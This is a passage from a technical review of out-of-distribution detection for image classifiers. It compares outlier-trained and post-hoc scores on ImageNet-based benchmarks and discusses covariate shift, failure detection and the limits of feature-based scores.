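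This score measures whether an image is more like the ID images or the outliers, as a binary discriminator does. But Shen and colleagues did not compare it with a background class or a discriminator that shares the classifier's network. RecOE beats Outlier Exposure by about 26 points under the same training schedule, but we can't tell from this whether it would beat the simple baseline of 2022. With 1,000 similar classes, a score that doesn't depend on the classifier's confidence could have a large advantage over $s_3$, and a shared discriminator would have that advantage too.

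Learning only the two subspaces while keeping the plain network fixed gave an FPR of 46.8%, just 2.7 points better than Mahalanobis++ on the same network, so most of RecOE's improvement requires fine-tuning the network itself. The outlier subspace seems to add little. A version with only an ID subspace had an FPR of 38.2%, which differs from RecOE's result by 1.9 points, less than the standard deviation of that result over three runs (2.0 points).

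The result also depends on the outliers. In another test, Shen and colleagues used 100 ImageNet classes as ID and 800 others as outliers. RecOE had a lower FPR than Outlier Exposure (63.6% against 69.2%) but a lower AUROC (80.8% against 85.8%), so neither method was clearly better.

The average FPR is hard to interpret because the test sets contain ID images. A perfect detector would accept 95% of the ID images in each set. Based on the shares of ID images found by hand, its FPR would be about 57% on Places, 24% on Textures and 2% on iNaturalist. Its average over the four sets would be at least 21%, and about 35% if SUN is as contaminated as Places. RecOE's average of 36.3% is close to 35%, so some of its lead may come from rejecting photographs that do show ImageNet-1K objects.

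Testing on NINCO would remove those images, but most of NINCO's classes also exist in ImageNet-21K, so a network that used ImageNet-21K images as outliers may have trained on the supposedly unknown classes. A fair comparison would remove those classes from the outliers and then fine-tune RecOE, Outlier Exposure and a shared discriminator from the same starting network.

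## What detectors respond to when no outliers are used in training

RecOE, Outlier Exposure and the discriminators learn from examples of unfamiliar images, but most detectors don't. Post-hoc scores such as MSP, the maximum logit and Mahalanobis depend only on a classifier and its training images. Their construction doesn't specify which differences from those images should count. Yang and colleagues at Princeton, who built ImageNet-OOD from ImageNet's source collection, ran several experiments to find out which differences affect the scores.

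### New classes and new appearances

ImageNet-OOD isolates semantic shift, the appearance of new classes. Covariate shift, a change in how known classes look, alters the distribution of images, $p(x)$, but not the correct label for a given image, $p(y|x)$. Yang and colleagues represented covariate shift with three existing datasets: ImageNet-R (30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of 200 ImageNet-1K classes), ImageNet-C (photographs with added blur, noise and other corruptions) and ImageNet-Sketch.

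Besides those already described, the nine post-hoc scores tested include KNN, which measures the distance to the nearest training images in feature space; ReAct, which caps unusually large activations before computing the energy; and maximum cosine, which uses the angle between the features and each class's weights in the last layer.

A tattoo of a dog may be less like ImageNet than a photograph of an unknown kitchen appliance, which would make it easier to flag. To control for this, Yang and colleagues used a network trained without labels on a separate photo collection to measure how far each image was from its nearest ImageNet-1K image. They then divided ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD each into 100 groups of images with similar distances, and computed each group's AUROC against ImageNet-1K.

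At similar distances, ViM, energy and ReAct flagged ImageNet-R images more readily than images of new classes. Yang and colleagues fitted a line relating AUROC to distance for each dataset. For the energy score, the 95% confidence interval of the intercept was 85.0% to 87.4% for ImageNet-R and 75.5% to 77.9% for the new classes in ImageNet-OOD. The two intervals overlapped for MSP. The intercept is the AUROC the line predicts at distance zero, so the ten-point gap applies to real images only if the two lines have similar slopes. The distance comes from a single network, which may miss differences that matter to the classifier.

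Yang and colleagues illustrate the effect with one photograph of an ostrich. A ResNet-50 classified it correctly with nearly 100% confidence, and MSP, energy, ViM and ReAct all scored it higher than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images. They then zoomed in on the ostrich. The prediction stayed the same and the confidence was still 98%, but the photograph now ranked above 95.3% of ImageNet-OOD images by MSP, 83.7% by energy, 61.6% by ViM and 61.4% by ReAct.

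Classifiers get many ImageNet-R images wrong, so a detector that flags them may be doing its job. Yang and colleagues therefore also counted only images that the classifier got right. They set each threshold so that the detector rejected 75% of ImageNet-OOD, and measured the percentage of correctly classified images that it rejected as well:

| Score | ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
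| MSP | 18.0 | 41.9 | 53.6 |
| Maximum logit | 17.8 | 58.7 | 65.6 |
| Energy | 19.3 | 61.2 | 67.4 |
| ViM | 22.2 | 68.8 | 85.3 |
| ReAct | 27.1 | 68.0 | 73.5 |
| KNN | 57.8 | 83.1 | 92.3 |
| Mahalanobis | 59.0 | 80.2 | 91.7 |

MSP and the maximum logit discard about the same share of correct predictions on ordinary photographs, but on ImageNet-R the maximum logit discards 17 percentage points more than MSP.

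### Untrained networks

Yang and colleagues also ran seven scores on five ResNet-50s with random weights. They reasoned that a sound detector should have an AUROC of about 50% on every test set, because an untrained network has learned nothing about any class. The scores had AUROCs of about 50% on ImageNet-OOD, but they tended to flag blurred ImageNet-C images as OOD and to rate noisy ImageNet-C images and ImageNet-R images as more in-distribution than ImageNet-1K. The results were similar for an untrained Wide ResNet and, except with ViM, for an untrained DenseNet.

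This shows that some of the response to image quality comes from the architecture and the score, before any learning. It doesn't explain the results on trained networks, though, because untrained networks rate ImageNet-R images as familiar, while trained ones flag them as out-of-distribution. The 50% standard is also debatable for scores such as Mahalanobis and KNN. Even on an untrained network, these compare each image with the ImageNet training images, and a blurred photograph can differ meaningfully from those.

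### Gains over MSP

The next table gives the AUROC in percent, averaged over 13 convolutional networks trained only on ImageNet-1K. In the last column, ImageNet-R replaces ImageNet-1K as the ID test set, since the ImageNet-R images show known classes.

| Score | ImageNet-1K against OpenImage-O | ImageNet-1K against ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R against ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 48.0 |
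| Maximum logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 40.4 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 38.9 |
| Maximum cosine | 85.8 | 80.7 | 36.3 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 35.9 |
| ASH | 90.1 | 79.5 | 46.2 |
| ReAct | 82.7 | 63.4 | 35.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 64.8 | 37.8 |
| KNN | 76.0 | 59.3 | 36.9 |

On OpenImage-O, ASH beat MSP by 5.5 points and ViM beat it by 4.3. On ImageNet-OOD, neither improved on MSP, and the largest gain was 0.9 points, by the maximum cosine. All nine detectors scored below 50% in the last column, so they usually ranked a photograph of a new class above a painting or toy of a known one.

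Yang and colleagues looked at the images on which ViM and ASH disagreed most with MSP. ViM gave low scores to texture-like images, and ASH gave low scores to images containing text. OpenImage-O has more such images than ImageNet-OOD, which suggests that part of the earlier gains came from style. Another possible cause is that many ImageNet-OOD classes are closely related to ImageNet-1K classes, which makes them harder to detect regardless of style.

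These results don't cover transformers or networks pretrained on larger datasets, where Mahalanobis and its normalized version did best on NINCO.

### New-class detection and failure detection

Whether a detector should reject a sketch of a dog depends on its purpose. In new-class detection, the detector should accept the sketch as ID because it shows a known class. In failure detection, the detector should reject whatever the classifier gets wrong and accept everything it gets right. It should therefore reject the sketch only if the classifier mislabels it, and the same rule applies to an ordinary ImageNet-1K photograph.

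Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that papers on OOD detection usually present their methods as a way to catch a classifier's errors but test them only on new classes. In one of their examples, a classifier that distinguishes apes from bears might receive a photograph of an ape species that was missing from its training images. People can disagree about whether the photograph is an outlier, but it is easier to determine whether the classifier labels it correctly.

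One recommended measure is AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve. To compute it, we sort the predictions by score, find the error rate among the accepted predictions at every threshold, and average these rates. For example, if a classifier makes five predictions and those ranked third and fifth are wrong, the error rates when accepting one to five predictions are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, so the AURC is about 0.20. A score that ranked both errors last would have an AURC of 0.13. Making fewer errors also lowers the AURC, so a method can't improve its AURC by making the classifier produce more errors that are easy to spot.

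Jaeger and colleagues compared 13 scores on six datasets. These are some of their AURCs, multiplied by 1,000, for a transformer trained on CIFAR-100 (lower is better):

| Test images | MSP | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 14.2 | 23.5 | 21.4 |
| Known categories, unseen subclasses | 70.0 | 86.1 | 158 |
| Corrupted images | 69.0 | 79.0 | 83.4 |
| New classes (CIFAR-10) | 238 | 226 | 219 |

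The maximum logit and Mahalanobis detectors beat MSP only on the new classes. On all the other data, MSP or a version of it averaged over several random passes through the network was best or close to best.

Jaeger and colleagues also found that standard 32-bit arithmetic puts MSP at a disadvantage. When a classifier is very confident, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the top probability to exactly 1, so all such images get the same score. This happened for 82% of the CIFAR-10 test images on their transformer. Switching to 64-bit numbers raised MSP's AUROC for detecting errors from 85.9% to 94.9%, and from 88.9% to 94.4% on a dataset made from ImageNet images. Some published gains over MSP on transformers may therefore come from rounding.

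Yang and colleagues confirmed the advantage of MSP in failure detection. With the ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-OOD images combined, its AUROC was 86.9%, compared with 84.8% for the maximum cosine and 84.1% for the maximum logit. But the maximum logit had beaten MSP by 0.7 points in new-class detection on the same images. To explain this, they split the ID images by whether the classifier got them right. Each entry below is the probability, in percent, that a random image from the first group scores above one from the second:

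| Score | Correct ID above OOD | Misclassified ID above OOD | Correct ID above misclassified ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 86.9 | 54.7 | 86.4 |
| Maximum logit | 86.3 | 61.8 | 77.7 |
| Energy | 85.4 | 62.4 | 76.2 |

The AUROC for new-class detection is the average of the first two columns, weighted by the share of ID images in each group. The networks classify about 78% of the images correctly, so after weighting, the maximum logit loses 0.5 points on the correct ones and gains 1.6 on the misclassified ones. Failure detection combines the first and last columns. With 11,000 misclassified images and 31,807 OOD images, the last column gets about a quarter of the weight, which is enough to put MSP ahead.

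The maximum logit is therefore no better than MSP at catching new classes. It mostly gives higher scores to ID images that the classifier gets wrong. This still improves new-class detection, because a misclassified dog belongs to a known class and should not be flagged, but it harms a system that needs to avoid errors.

Yang and colleagues conclude that recent detectors improved on older benchmarks in this way. Their breakdown covers only ImageNet-OOD, so it is indirect evidence about the older benchmarks. On OpenImage-O, the maximum logit scored 3.3 points higher than MSP in new-class detection and 0.8 points lower in failure detection, which is consistent with their conclusion. Jaeger and colleagues had proposed removing misclassified ID images when testing on new classes, which would prevent such gains.

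*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) later reached a similar conclusion about errors on known classes. It found that simple scores based on the softmax probabilities detected these errors best on both convolutional networks and transformers. For new classes, the best family of scores depended on the network and on how different the new classes were from the known ones.

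### Uncertainty is not novelty

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues argue that if the available scores respond to the wrong things, a better score can't fix the problem. A classifier trained only on known classes learns what separates those classes from one another. A network can learn to distinguish cars from trucks without learning what distinguishes either from a dog, and if the dog shares a feature with trucks, the network may classify it as a truck with high confidence.

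Logit-based scores measure how uncertain the classifier is about the label, so they can flag ambiguous images of known classes and miss images of new classes that the classifier labels confidently. To demonstrate the first error, Li, Lu and colleagues took ImageNet-1K images to which human annotators had given several valid labels, such as photographs containing two known objects. Logit-based scores separated these from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%.

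For the second kind of error, they trained a small network on the cars and trucks of CIFAR-10 and tested it on images of dogs. It was about as confident that the dogs were trucks as it was for real trucks. At a larger scale, they used the *striped* class from Textures. ImageNet classifiers were so confident on these images that logit-based scores did no better than chance.

The *striped* example is weaker than it looks, because the class includes many photographs of zebras, and high confidence is correct on those. An example from language has a similar flaw. A model trained on one dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted at least 95% of the examples from a second dataset, SNLI. Both datasets use the same three labels, so this is covariate shift, and a model that still answers correctly should accept the examples. The examples with multi-label photographs and dogs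 don't have these problems.

### Distance is not novelty

Feature-based scores measure how far an image's features are from those of the training images. Li, Lu and colleagues identify two reasons this can fail.

A classifier's features may not distinguish OOD images from ID ones. One study trained a ResNet-18 on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10, then tested it on dogs. The features of the dogs overlapped almost completely with those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 53.7%. To measure this problem on ImageNet-1K, the study trained a linear classifier, the "oracle", on the features of both ID and OOD images. It calls the oracle's errors irreducible because the features don't allow any better separation.

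"Oracle" is too strong a name for a linear classifier, which can only divide the feature space with a flat boundary. If OOD images surrounded the ID images, the oracle would fail while a distance score worked well. The oracle's error is a reasonable estimate of how much information is missing from the features, but other feature-based scores could have lower error.

Even when the features differ between ID and OOD images, a detector trained only on ID images has no information about which differences to use. Li, Lu and colleagues give a one-dimensional example. Suppose ID values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD values have the same spread around 2. Scoring each value by its distance from 0 gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Scoring smaller values as more likely to be ID gives 92.1%, the best possible, but we would only choose that score if we knew that OOD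 values tend to be larger.

The loss grows with the number of features. Suppose an image has 100 independent features and OOD images differ in just one of them, by the same two standard deviations. A score that uses only that feature still reaches an AUROC of 92%. The squared distance adds random variation from the other 99, so its AUROC falls to about 58%. With 2,048 features, as in a ResNet-50, it would be about 52%. Real OOD images differ in more than one feature, so real detectors do better.

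Li, Lu and colleagues used the OOD images to find the most useful directions in the feature spaces of four ImageNet networks. Restricting the Mahalanobis detector to those directions raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the directions didn't transfer, and those that helped a transformer detect ImageNet-OOD made it worse at detecting Textures and iNaturalist.

Balachandran proves a related result, that when ID and OOD data are normally distributed with equal covariance, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score depends on the size of the shift between their means, measured in standard deviations, but not on its direction. A detector fitted only to ID data therefore can't use the direction, while a classifier trained on both groups can.

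The Mahalanobis distance can also emphasize the wrong directions, since it gives less weight to those in which training features vary most. Li, Lu and colleagues gradually replaced the estimated covariance of ResNet-50 features with the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. As they did, the covariance fit the ID features less well, but detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved.

In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on photographs of skin lesions without ink marks and tested whether detectors would flag photographs with them. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis detector was 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles the lesions, than for black ink, which doesn't. Changes in color lay mostly along high-variance directions, which the Mahalanobis score gives little weight. Most of the 40 methods they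 tested did worse on marks that looked unlike the lesions, and the drop was largest for feature-based methods.

### Do bigger models or combined scores help?

Li, Lu and colleagues also tested common remedies and found that none removed the error. Adding a normalized Mahalanobis score to MSP helped some networks on Textures but gave no clear advantage on ImageNet-OOD or iNaturalist. ViM, which also combines features and logits, was no more consistent. If known and unknown images have the same features, they also have the same logits, so combining features and logits can't separate them.

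Another remedy is to measure uncertainty about the model's parameters, for instance by comparing several trained networks. This uncertainty shrinks as ID data accumulate and would vanish with unlimited ID data, even though OOD images would still exist. In a three-class experiment, detection got worse as the training set grew.

Li, Lu and colleagues tested twelve networks of increasing size and found that detection improved slowly with size. Even with the largest, a DINOv2 model with internet-scale pretraining, the linear oracle had an error of over 5% on ImageNet-OOD. The best ordinary score did worse, and using the OOD images to choose the useful directions closed much of the gap. Outlier Exposure changes what the network learns, but Li, Lu and colleagues object that the network can still only answer with known classes.

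### Are the detectors still useful as filters?

A score can be useful without measuring exactly the right thing. Balachandran, responding to Li, Lu and colleagues, accepts that detectors fitted only to ID data do worse than a classifier trained on both ID and OOD data. But the gap was often small in experiments on images, text and documents. It was 0.1 points of AUROC for CIFAR-10 against house numbers and 2 to 10 points for most sets of OOD classes close to the ID ones. The largest gap, 29 points, was for one topic from a set of newsgroup posts. These tests were much smaller than ImageNet. An earlier version of the paper reported that the gap grows as the OOD data get closer to the ID data, but Balachandran retracted this because the measure of closeness was itself a detection score.

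The table of rejected images shows that using MSP to remove 75% of the new-class images in ImageNet-OOD also discards 18% of the correct predictions on ordinary photographs. This could be acceptable if a person can review the rejected images, but is less so if new classes are rare, because most rejections would then be mistakes.

Outside image classification, detectors can be much weaker. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict material properties, covers 264 settings. Choosing the best distance-based detector in each setting gave a mean AUROC of only 55.3%. The detectors closed at most 37% of the gap between withholding predictions at random and withholding exactly the right ones.

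### Should a detector flag covariate shift?

The experiments with ImageNet-R count against the detectors only if detectors should accept images of known classes whose appearance has changed. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on combining several detectors, states the usual convention that such images are ID because the classifier should be able to handle them. Li, Lu and colleagues add that designers build networks and augment training images so that predictions stay the same when an image is shifted or blurred. Using those predictions to detect a change in appearance works against that goal.

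Anthony and colleagues take the opposite position for medical images. They count photographs with ink marks as OOD because such marks are absent from the training data and make the classifier less accurate. In a hospital, a person can look at the flagged photographs, and an undetected error can be serious.

Under failure detection, a detector should reject the marked photograph only if the classifier gets it wrong. The results on correctly classified images are therefore the most damaging part of Yang and colleagues' evidence. ViM would discard 69% of the ImageNet-R images that the classifier labeled correctly, which is a mistake under both new-class detection and failure detection.

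Covariate shift can also affect images of known and unknown classes together, as when the weather changes for everything a camera sees. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) tested this on ImageNet-based data and found that the AUROC of detectors that rely on statistics of the training images fell to around 50%. Every image is then far from the training data, so distance no longer helps to tell new classes from old ones.

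### What pretrained features can do

The third reply is that strong features do contain the differences that matter, at least for many new classes. EVA02-L, the accurate transformer from the 2026 comparison by Rozumnyi and colleagues, reached AUROCs of 96.7% on NINCO and 96.2% on ImageNet-OOD with its best post-hoc score. The linear oracle on DINOv2 had an error of over 5% on ImageNet-OOD, which means an AUROC below 95%, even though only the oracle had seen OOD images in training. So the "irreducible" error depends on the network's features and can fall when they improve.

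This comparison favors EVA02-L because it was pretrained on ImageNet-21K. Li, Lu and colleagues saw the same effect in their tests of 54 models: MSP's detection performance rose sharply for networks with that pretraining, while their accuracy hardly changed. They accept that pretraining on many classes usually helps, especially when it includes images similar to the OOD ones. This objection applies less to the NINCO result. On the harder Fi-ImageNet-1k, EVA02-L reached only 84.2%.

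A network's features also depend on how it was trained. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 ResNet-50s that differed only in their training recipe and found that classification accuracy did not reliably predict OOD detection performance. Many of the 21 detection scores it tested worked best with the standard recipe.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier offer a partial solution. They measured eight properties of a classifier's last-layer features, such as how tightly each class clusters, and used them to predict a shortlist of scores that would work well. They trained the predictor on one architecture, and it needed no OOD images for a new network. On a second architecture, the best score on the shortlist came closer to the best available score than any single fixed choice did, cutting the average shortfall by 55% to 80%. The tests used small images. The method also chooses among existing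 scores, so it can't supply information that the features lack.

### What this means for p(i|x)

Li, Lu and colleagues conclude that a detector should estimate $p(\text{OOD}|x)$, the probability that an image comes from a different distribution. If training outliers stand in for the OOD images, this probability is $1-p(i|x)$. A detector trained with outliers therefore estimates the right kind of quantity, but only for the outliers it was trained on.

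In the one-dimensional example, a binary discriminator trained on outliers around 2 learns to give smaller values higher ID scores. Its AUROC is 92.1% when the OOD test values are also around 2, but only 7.9% when they are around −2, because it then usually scores them higher than the ID values. Scoring by distance from 0 gives an AUROC of 85.5% in both cases.

The distance score depends on an assumption too. If we trained the discriminator on outliers half around 2 and half around −2, it would ideally rank inputs exactly by their distance from 0. Scoring by distance therefore amounts to assuming that unfamiliar inputs are equally likely on every side. Using the relative Mahalanobis score instead amounts to assuming that outliers follow the Gaussian fitted to all training images.

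Li, Lu and colleagues observed in an experiment with CIFAR-100 that detection depends on the outliers used in training. They trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with an extra class for outliers that contained cups and skyscrapers. The network detected bottles and cans well, since these resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to anything in the outlier class.

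Some researchers consider an extra class for outliers the most natural solution if the training outliers represent what the detector will receive, but often unrealistic. A self-driving car, for instance, will keep encountering new kinds of objects. A detector can instead learn from the inputs it receives after deployment. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* does this with incoming batches that mix known and unknown images under the same change in conditions, and reports lowering the FPR by 40 points on shifted data and 19 points on clean data. Such a method needs enough unknown images to learn from, so it can't help with the first one that arrives.
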